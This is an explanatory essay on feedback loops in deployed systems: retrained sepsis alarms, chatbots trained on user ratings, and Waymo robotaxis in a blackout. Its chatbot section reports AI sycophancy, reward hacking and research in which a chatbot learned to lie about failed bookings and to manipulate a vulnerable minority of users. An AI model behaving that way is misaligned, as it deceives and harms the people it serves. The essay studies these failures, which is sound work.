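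An alarm that is already in use can also affect the labels it is tested against. The study counted a patient as septic only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and if there were signs of organ damage. An alert can prompt a clinician to order the culture and antibiotics. Some patients with high scores may therefore have counted as septic partly because the score was high, which would make the model look better than it is. This could also favour the new version over the old one, since only the new version's alerts reached anybody. Like crimes that no patrol sees, infections that nobody treated have no label in the records.

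Wong and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' reactions to the alarm could be a problem, but give two reasons for thinking it is a small one. First, the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived did not differ from historical rates. Second, the hospitals had already used the old version, so staff had little reason to change their habits. However, the unchanged rate does not rule out an effect. The alarm could have led clinicians to label more patients as septic while also preventing some cases through earlier treatment, and these two effects could have cancelled out.

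### When treatment removes the predicted outcome

A sepsis alarm is meant to change the outcomes it predicts, so a successful alarm causes its own distribution shift. To address this kind of shift, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* proposed in 2019 that hospitals track a model's performance and retrain it periodically. However, retraining a successful alarm can create new problems.

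In this invented example, a hospital has a group of similar patients, and 20% of them would develop sepsis without extra care. Engineers train a model on records from before the alarm, and it correctly predicts 20%. Staff now give these patients extra care, in proportion to the predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk prevents half a percentage point of sepsis:

observed rate = 20 − 0.5 × predicted risk

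When the model predicts a sepsis rate of 20%, the observed rate falls to 10%. The engineers see that the model predicts twice as many cases as occur, so they retrain it on the new records, and it then predicts 10%. Staff become a little less vigilant, and the rate rises to 15%. The table shows four versions of the model at this hospital and at a second one, where staff respond more strongly and each point of predicted risk prevents 1.2 points of sepsis, until no cases are left to prevent.

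| Version | Response 0.5: predicted | Response 0.5: observed | Response 1.2: predicted | Response 1.2: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 15% | 12.5% | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 13.75% | 0% | 20% |

In the first hospital, the predictions settle near 13.3%. The observed rate is then also 13.3%, so every check of predictions against outcomes shows a perfect match. But the figure understates the risk to a patient who gets no extra care, which is still 20%. A doctor who reads "13%" and decides that the patient can wait has misunderstood the number, because it reflects the risk with extra care.

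In the second hospital, engineers retrain the model whenever its predictions stop matching the outcomes, as many guidelines recommend, but the predictions never stabilize. Every other version of the model predicts no risk, so staff give no extra care and one patient in five develops sepsis.

These predictions are *self-defeating*, or self-negating, because they make the predicted outcome less likely. Retraining has a different effect when predictions are *self-fulfilling*, meaning that they make the outcome more likely. If each point of predicted risk added half a point to the observed rate, the predictions in the example would climb with each retraining from 20% to 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and settle at 40%, twice the original risk.

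### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues gave this process a general mathematical form. They call the link between a model and the data its use produces the *distribution map*. In the first hospital, the map gives an observed rate of 20 minus half the predicted risk. Each retraining finds the model with the lowest error on the current data. The hospital then starts using that model, which produces new data according to the map.

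A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model, as with 13.3% in the first hospital. A model is *performatively optimal* if its error on the data that it produces is lower than the error of any other model on the data that *that* model would produce. These two can be different models. With p as the predicted risk and r = 0.2 − 0.5p as the observed rate, both written as fractions, the average squared error is:

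r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = 0.2 − 0.9p + 2p²

The average error is smallest at p = 0.225, where it is 0.099, compared with 0.116 for the stable model, which predicts 13.3%. Yet when the model that predicts 22.5% is in use, only 8.75% of patients develop sepsis, so its prediction is more than twice the actual rate. Its average error is lower because exaggerating the risk leads to more care and therefore fewer cases, and outcomes are easier to predict when few patients develop sepsis.

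Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is much easier to check than optimality. Engineers can check whether a model is stable by testing it on the data produced while it is in use. To find an optimal model, they need to know how the data would change under every other model, and a hospital could learn this directly only by trying models, including bad ones, on patients.

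The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a single stable model:

ε < γ / β

- ε is the *sensitivity*, or how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. In the first hospital it is 0.5.
- γ is the *strong convexity* of the error. It measures how sharply the error curve bends upwards around its lowest point, at a minimum. With a sharp bend, moving a little away from the best setting costs a lot, which holds the retrained model in place.
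- β is the *smoothness*. It limits how much the slope of the error curve can change when the data or the settings change, and therefore how hard a given change in the data can pull on the model.

For the squared error in the example, γ and β are both 2, so γ/β is 1 and the sensitivity has to be below 1. The first hospital's sensitivity of 0.5 meets this condition, but the second's, at 1.2, does not. Under the theorem, each retraining also multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.5 for the first hospital. The versions in the table are 6.7, 3.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points away from 13.3%, so the distance roughly halves each time, consistent with this bound.

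Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing, even if the data respond only very weakly to the model. Epic's first version was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which provides the required strong convexity if the penalty is the usual squared kind. The theorem also requires the error to change smoothly with the model's settings, but the second version is built from decision trees, whose splits jump from one value to another. Retraining the second version may well settle anyway, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

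### An epidemic during the loop

The theorem assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, which is false during an epidemic. Lee and Zrnic, whose formula for mixed shifts appeared in the first section, study retraining when outside conditions also change.

Suppose the first hospital's predictions have settled at 13.3%, and an epidemic then raises the untreated risk from 20% to 30%. The observed rate jumps to 23.3%, and successive retrained models predict 23.3%, 18.3% and 20.8% before settling at 20%. The untreated risk has risen by 10 points, but the stable prediction has risen by only 6.7. Someone who mistook the new prediction for the untreated risk would think that risk was back at its pre-epidemic level.

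If the epidemic comes in waves, the result is worse. In this example, the untreated risk alternates between 20% in a quiet season and 30% in a wave, and the hospital retrains the model after each season. Without any response by staff, each model would be one season out of date, predicting 20% during a wave and 30% in a quiet season. With a response of 0.5, the predictions settle into a cycle of 6.7% during each wave and 26.7% in each quiet season. The model used in a wave was trained on data from a quiet season, when high predictions had led to a lot of care and few cases. Patients therefore get the least extra care when they are in the most danger, and the delay in the data causes prediction errors twice as large as it would without the feedback.

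This example simplifies Lee and Zrnic's setup. They mix two groups of data, one that responds to the predictive model and one that does not, rather than adding an outside change to everybody's risk. They measure how much extra error retraining accumulates compared with the model that would be stable at each moment. Their bound on this extra error grows with the total distance the stable model moves over time. Retraining on recent data therefore works well when the outside world changes slowly, but the bound gives much less assurance when the changes are large and frequent.

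Data that the model does not affect can help, though. At the second hospital, predictions swung between 20% and 0%. If half of its records came from patients whose care doesn't depend on the alarm, the rate among those patients would stay at 20%. The response in the combined records would then be half as strong, 0.6 instead of 1.2, and the predictions would settle at 12.5%.

Lee and Zrnic tested this trade-off in a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people, in which some applicants changed their finances to get a more favorable prediction. A larger unresponsive group reduced the extra error if that group's data stayed fixed, but increased it if the data changed at random in every round. A hospital's records from wards without the alarm might therefore make its model more stable in an ordinary year but less stable in a year like 2020.

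### Recovering the untreated risk

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about retraining. He assumes the average outcome has two parts, a *stable signal* that does not depend on the model and a feedback part proportional to the model's prediction. The sepsis example has this form, with a stable signal of 20 and a feedback factor of −0.5. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to calculate both numbers, if nothing else changes.

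The first three models in the example predict 20, 10 and 15, a change of −10 and then +5. Dividing the second change by the first gives the feedback, 5 / −10 = −0.5. The stable signal is the second prediction minus the feedback times the first, or 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. So the engineers can recover the untreated risk without leaving anyone untreated or waiting for the predictions to settle.

This method fails if the untreated risk changes in the meantime, as Hardt notes. Suppose the epidemic arrives after the second model, and the third predicts 25 instead of 15. The same calculation gives a feedback of 15 / −10 = −1.5 and a stable signal of 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40. The true feedback is −0.5, and the true stable signal has been 30 since the epidemic began. The engineers would overestimate the staff's response by a factor of three and think untreated patients are in much more danger than they are.

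Hardt also offers a remedy for feedback strong enough to keep the predictions swinging. If engineers add a penalty for large predictions when they retrain, the predictions settle. In the second hospital, a penalty half as heavy as the squared error would produce predictions of 13.3%, 2.7%, 11.2% and 4.4%, which slowly approach 7.4%. But 11.1% of the patients would then develop sepsis, and 20% would do so without extra care, so the prediction is too low by either standard. Hardt gives a formula for correcting it, but engineers need to know how strong the feedback is to use it.

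A low prediction would matter less if the model still ranked patients correctly, because staff could lower the alarm threshold. The ranking survives if all patients respond equally to care, but they don't, and Hardt's equations allow for this. Suppose group A has an untreated risk of 20% and responds well to care, with a response of 0.8, while group B has an untreated risk of 15% and responds little, with a response of 0.2. The stable predictions are 20 / 1.8 = 11.1% for A and 15 / 1.2 = 12.5% for B. The retrained model therefore ranks B above A, so a busy ward would first treat the patients who are at lower risk without treatment and whom care helps less.

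*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) proposes a different approach, predicting what the outcome would be if the hospital did not use the system. Under the paper's assumptions, this prediction stays the same when engineers retrain the model. In the example it would remain at 20%, and a doctor could read it as a patient's risk without the alarm. It would look wrong in an ordinary accuracy check, though, because only 10% of the patients would develop sepsis with the system in use. The method needs some data collected while the system is not in use, and a later section covers how hospitals can keep collecting it.

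### Accurate predictions that do harm

A model can pass the usual accuracy checks even when its self-fulfilling predictions cause deaths. As discussed earlier, Fybish and Susnjak described doctors who withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts death. Suppose that of 100 patients with a certain illness, 40 would die with full treatment and 90 without it. A model trained on records from before a new drug was introduced predicts a 90% risk of death. Doctors consider treatment futile and withdraw it, and 90 patients die.

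The model predicted a 90% risk of death, and 90% of the patients died, so it is perfectly calibrated and retraining would not change it. Its average squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A model that predicted 40% and led doctors to treat everybody would score worse, with an error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, even though 50 fewer patients would die. Its error would be higher because it is harder to predict which patients will die when 40% of them do than when nearly all of them do.

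In the sepsis example, a model that exaggerated the risk and so prevented cases did better by the same standard. A model does well by this standard if it makes outcomes more predictable, and it is a matter of luck whether that is good for patients. A hospital therefore has to measure what happens to patients when it uses a model, as well as how often the model is right. Wong and colleagues did not design the 2026 sepsis validation to measure effects on outcomes such as deaths.

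### Observations and simulations

The external shift is better documented than the retraining loop. Hospitals recorded the surge in alerts and Michigan paused them, although the 24-hospital study did not measure how far accuracy fell. The evidence for the retraining loop comes mainly from proofs and from simulations outside medicine. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants whose reactions they programmed, as did Lee and Zrnic, and Hardt's main example is a video platform. None of the three followed a hospital model through successive retrainings, so the example's response of 0.5 cannot be compared with a measured one.

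The response was probably weak for Epic's first version. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, and an alarm that people ignore can't change many outcomes. With a response of 0.05, the example settles at 19%, close to the untreated risk. The loop should be stronger for alarms that work, so retraining one on the records of patients it helped would be riskier than retraining one that staff mostly ignore. The same comment reports that TREWS, an alarm developed at Johns Hopkins with nurses and intensive-care doctors, reduced deaths from sepsis in a prospective study at several sites.

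Something close to the first step of the loop has probably already happened. All four health systems in the 2026 validation used the first version of Epic's sepsis model before switching to the second, which they fine-tuned on their own past patients. If the training records date from the years when the first version was in use, they include patients whose care its alarms influenced. Any later fine-tuning would draw on patients treated under the second version, and doctors have more reason to act on its alerts than on the first version's.

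## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

While hospital alarms learn from what happened to patients, a chatbot can also learn from whether people liked its answers. This signal arrives within seconds and costs the developer almost nothing. Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, was an early example of the risk of letting users shape a chatbot. Users soon got it to post racist messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

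Many of Tay's users wanted it to misbehave. A chatbot can develop *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users excessively, even if no users intend it. Users click thumbs-up on answers that please them, and the developer trains the next version to get more of those clicks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI explained what went wrong with that month's update in two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

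OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers and then uses *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The relative weights of the signals shape the model's behaviour.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither post-mortem separates the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

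Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new model behaved:

- *Offline evaluations*, which test a model on prepared questions without real users, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.
- In an *A/B test*, a small number of users got the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
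- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. The hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while.

OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on this change because a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to earn more of them in a trial too, whether or not its answers have improved.

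The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a *Bloomberg* report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation), and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

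OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It did not promise to stop using ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because he doubted anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong (quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*).

### How a small preference becomes a habit

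Training can turn a slight preference into a near-constant behaviour. In an invented example, users describe their plans to a chatbot, which either agrees or points out flaws. At first it agrees 20% of the time.

1. Users rate some of the replies. They give a thumbs-up to 52% of the agreeing replies they rate and 48% of the candid ones.
2. Engineers use these ratings to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how users would rate any reply. It gives agreeing replies a score of 0.52 and candid ones 0.48.
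3. The chatbot goes through reinforcement learning with these scores as its reward.

A common form of this training includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds that the chatbot agrees become:

new odds = old odds × e^(g/β)

g is the agreeing reply's advantage in reward, here 0.04, and β is the strength of the penalty, say 0.005. The old odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by e⁸, or about 3,000, so the chatbot now agrees 99.9% of the time. Nearly half of the rated candid replies got a thumbs-up, but users will hardly ever see one again. The training looks for the reply with the higher score, however small the difference, much as the police urn sent nearly all patrols to an area with slightly more crime.

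Other reward signals can prevent this. Suppose the primary signal favours candid replies by 0.03. Suppose also that the ratings, after being halved in weight, favour agreement by 0.02, and that an unrelated change to the training favours agreement by another 0.02.

| Signals in use | Advantage of agreeing | Agreeing replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | −0.03 | under 0.1% |
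| Primary signal and ratings | −0.01 | 3% |
| Primary signal and the other change | −0.01 | 3% |
| All three | +0.01 | 65% |

Engineers who tested each addition separately would see sycophancy fall from 20% to 3%, but adding both makes it rise. This shows how changes that look harmless one at a time could together produce a sycophantic model, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's explanation is correct.

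A neural network trained on real people's answers amplified their bias in a related way. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The network, trained on their 5,000 answers, chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

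The amplification came from noise in the labels. When the researchers trained the network on correct labels and switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When they used random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", the network labeled every set "more sad". Random labels are unrelated to the sets, so the more common label was always the best guess. Thumbs-up ratings are noisy too, because people click for many reasons or don't click at all.

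### Products trained on real ratings

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test on a live product that isolated the effect of training on approval better than the GPT-4o update did. Users could leave a "Love Reaction" on a chatbot's message. The developers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, each of which received at least a million prompts. The version that gave the predicted reactions a moderate weight got 9.7% more Love Reactions than the version that gave them no weight, and the version that gave them a large weight got 28% more.

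The version with the large weight also started ending conversations unnecessarily. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes another chatbot in public use, offers a possible explanation. That chatbot's developers found that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a reward model trained on these ratings learned to favour flattery. If users of the chatbot discussed above also tended to react at the end, a model could get more reactions by ending conversations sooner.

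The same developers found other biases in the ratings. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the concrete answer that followed, so the reward model scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. The balance of positive and negative ratings also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so the reward model could predict a rating from the activity alone. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using predicted ratings as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They now use them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

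### Simulated users and a vulnerable minority

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users, because it would be unethical to train a chatbot on the ratings of vulnerable people to see how much harm it learned to do. One language model acted as the chatbot, and another simulated the users and their ratings. The researchers repeatedly collected conversations, selected those with especially good or especially bad ratings, and retrained the chatbot on both groups. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all of the simulated situations.

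| Situation | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Hearing that the booking had worked | To lie, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
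| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In most of these tests, all simulated users rewarded it, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. The researchers therefore repeated the test of those conversations with a mixed population. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful wishes when only 2% of users rewarded this. It identified those users from descriptions of their character and gave the others appropriate advice.

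An invented example shows why training would produce this split. Of 1,000 users, 20 are vulnerable. Encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 90% of the vulnerable users and 10% of the others, while good advice gets one from 30% of the vulnerable users and 80% of the others. Giving everybody good advice gets 6 + 784 = 790 thumbs-up, and encouraging everybody gets 116. But encouraging the 20 and advising the 980 gets 18 + 784 = 802, so training favours treating the two groups differently. On the company's dashboard, this would look like a modest improvement in satisfaction, from 79.0% to 80.2%.

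Standard tests did not detect the problem either. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using a second model to discard harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. In the booking test, however, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to nudge users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as harmful.

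The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and their models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, are now mainly of historical interest. They also told the chatbot that the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent, although the result held without such an explicit label. OpenAI's post-mortems describe a model that flattered users in general rather than singling out a minority. However, a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has the kind of information it would need to target particular users. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

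### Whether people prefer flattering answers

The loop can start only if people reward sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each person a sycophantic or a critical version.

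Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they said they were 13% more likely to use the sycophantic chatbot again for similar questions, and they trusted it more. These differences are modest, but the earlier example shows that training can turn a modest difference into a strong tendency.

In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic version also rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

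The experiments had no neutral version, so they don't quite make the comparison a chatbot developer would want. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier account of the research (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some participants may have preferred the sycophantic version because the alternative was harsh, and they might have liked a tactful chatbot that mentioned both sides just as much. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

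Cheng and colleagues also measured how sycophantic existing products were. Across the 11 models they tested between March and August 2025, the AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure excludes replies that took no clear position, which typically made up more than two thirds of a model's replies to general requests for advice. The researchers got similar results when they counted those replies in other ways.

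On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. This could reflect poor judgement as well as a tendency to please users, because the models had to give a one-word verdict and random answers would have favoured the poster 50% of the time.

This research used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the April update, so sycophancy was already present in models without that update's new reward signal. Ratings from paid workers can also reward agreement. Williams and colleagues note that researchers don't know how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text models first learn from.

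### Whether the change in people feeds back

If a biased system also makes its users more biased, their later answers could make the next system worse. In the second half of the faces experiment, Glickman and Sharot had a new group of 50 people judge each set of faces and then see the biased network's answer. These people called 50% of the sets "more sad" at first and 61% in the last block of trials. They gave each judgement before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias instead of just copying its answers.

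People who saw other people's answers did not become more biased, partly because those answers were less biased than the network's. Participants also gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI. They changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with a person.

The same influence can be useful. When people estimated the movement of dots, an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm shifted their judgements about as strongly, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People may therefore not notice that they are picking up a bias.

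These tasks involved faces and dots, not conversations, and the researchers did not complete the feedback loop by training another network on the final group's answers. The experiment with live chats about personal conflicts did not complete the loop either, because researchers measured people after one conversation and did not train a new chatbot on their ratings.

Evidence from deployed products covers only the earlier part of the feedback loop. Developers have seen ratings favour pleasing replies, and the Love Reaction test showed that training on approval changes how a chatbot behaves. The GPT-4o update produced sycophancy in a product used by hundreds of millions, though ratings were only one of several possible causes. The evidence that sycophancy changes users comes from experiments, and it is still a hypothesis that those users then rate replies differently and so make the next model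 more sycophantic.

That step could increase or reduce flattery. People who get used to praise might rate candid answers lower, and people who dislike flattery might leave, so that more of the ratings come from those who enjoy it. Or users might tire of praise and start giving it a thumbs-down. The complaints in April 2025 suggest that users resist very obvious flattery, but they might not resist subtler flattery. Whether repeated retraining would settle depends on how strongly users respond, as it does for a hospital alarm.

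### Ratings as evidence of what users want

There are also reasonable arguments for training on users' ratings. Users know what they came for, and a company that overrules them substitutes its own taste for theirs. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The user may be the only one who knows that a recipe failed or a program didn't run. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that predicted ratings largely agreed with the developers' main reward model about which versions were better. Paid raters can be fooled too, although a chatbot usually knows nothing about them and can't tailor its flattery to them.

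The false booking shows the limits of this defence, even if we accept the user's own preferences. The user wants a ticket, believes there is one, and sincerely gives a thumbs-up, but would give a thumbs-down at the airport. The rating measures immediate approval, while the benefit the user cares about comes later, if at all.

Advice about a quarrel is a harder case. Some people want comfort, and some are in the right, so fewer apologies are not always a bad outcome. The live-chat experiment did not measure whether participants' relationships later got better or worse. But participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". They apparently thought they were getting an impartial opinion, so their high ratings are weak evidence that they wanted flattery.

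In its first post-mortem, OpenAI blamed the April update on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. As an invented example, suppose 200 people ask a chatbot about leaving their jobs to open a café. Half get an enthusiastic reply, and 70 of them give it a thumbs-up. The other half get a candid reply, and 60 give it a thumbs-up. A year later, 30 people in the first group and 50 in the second say the advice helped them, so training on these later answers would favour candour.

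But later answers are much harder to collect. Many people won't reply, their cafés will have succeeded or failed for other reasons, and by then the company may have replaced the model. People who never apologised after a quarrel can't tell how an apology would have gone. A chatbot can also influence long-term satisfaction, for instance by making people depend on it. Williams and colleagues expect better methods of training on long conversations to make manipulation more effective. They tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns, but they attributed this to unstable training.

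## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

A *robotaxi* is a driverless taxi. In December 2025, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had more than 2,500 robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area and four other American metropolitan areas, according to the Cyprus Mail. On 20 December, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes to wait for advice from staff, who could not answer fast enough. Waymo suspended its service in the early evening.

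Before the blackout, Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns to cross. In some cases the software also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car stays stopped until the assistant answers. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the blackout, that it had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

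### The afternoon of 20 December

In January, Waymo (2026) filed its account of the afternoon of the blackout with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. The city filed its account in February in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also gives the views of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers.

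| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals fail. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic, and have to move it to let other units through. |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power. Emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline. |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual volume. |
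| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car blocks its way. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 p.m. | The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car blocks the street anyway, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher is still on hold with the company. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis. |

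Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. The car at the substation may have stopped for another reason, since the city does not say why it was there.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, about 60, staff or first responders had to retrieve the car. The city counted 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, in one case delaying it by 41 minutes. A quarter of the reports mentioned several robotaxis.

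Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. The calls averaged five minutes, but one lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, 911 operators were taking about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department 58% more. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company himself. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

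Most of the reports came after the suspension, which stopped new rides but left cars on the street. Those cars had to find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot past the same dark signals, and Waymo brought them back in waves.

### What the counts leave out

The figure of 1,593 is a count of stops, not of blocked streets or vehicles. The CPUC defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop by hand. The count may include cars that were waiting in congestion, and some of the cars that staff retrieved had parked out of the way. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but only 829 were in the area, and they averaged about two stops each.

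The 96% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it includes both a car that blocks an intersection for 40 minutes before driving off and one that waits beside the kerb for two minutes. Waymo gave the durations to the CPUC but claimed confidentiality, so the city could not see them.

The city acknowledges that its records cannot give a comprehensive view of how the robotaxis affected emergency services, because staff keep them to run those services. It is also hard to separate the delays that the stationary cars caused from those that the outage would have caused anyway. Busy staff also left some incidents unrecorded, and transport controllers reported more by word of mouth than anyone wrote down. First responders documented that they had moved robotaxis in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two.

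In January, a Waymo representative told the CPUC that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's dispatch records show three such instances, one of which held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

### A queue that stops half the fleet

A simple model with invented numbers shows how cars that handle most dark signals well can still jam a city's streets. In the model, a company has 800 cars in the blackout area. Each car reaches a dark signal every four minutes and requests help at 10% of them, or once every 40 minutes of driving. If all the cars are moving, staff receive 800 / 40 = 20 requests a minute, but they can answer only 10.

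The queue does not grow for ever, because a waiting car meets no more signals. With W cars waiting, new requests come only from the other 800 − W:

growth of the queue per minute = (800 − W) / 40 − 10

After ten minutes, 88 cars are waiting, and after an hour, 311. The number approaches 400, because the other 400 cars, which are still moving, then send 10 requests a minute, as many as staff can answer. A car that asks for help at that point waits 400 / 10 = 40 minutes.

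In the long run, each car therefore drives for 40 minutes and then stands still for 40 minutes. While driving, it meets ten dark signals, crosses nine without help and asks for help at the tenth. The software handles 90% of the signals, but half the fleet is blocking the road at any given time. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are therefore consistent with the traffic jams.

The outcome depends heavily on how often the cars ask:

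| Share of dark signals where a car asks | Requests per minute if all cars are moving | Cars waiting in the long run | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | No lasting queue | Short |
| 5% | 10 | Demand just equals capacity | Short on average |
| 6% | 12 | 133 | 13 minutes |
| 10% | 20 | 400 | 40 minutes |
| 20% | 40 | 600 | 60 minutes |

Below 5%, a company would notice little more than a busy afternoon. At 6%, a sixth of its cars are standing still.

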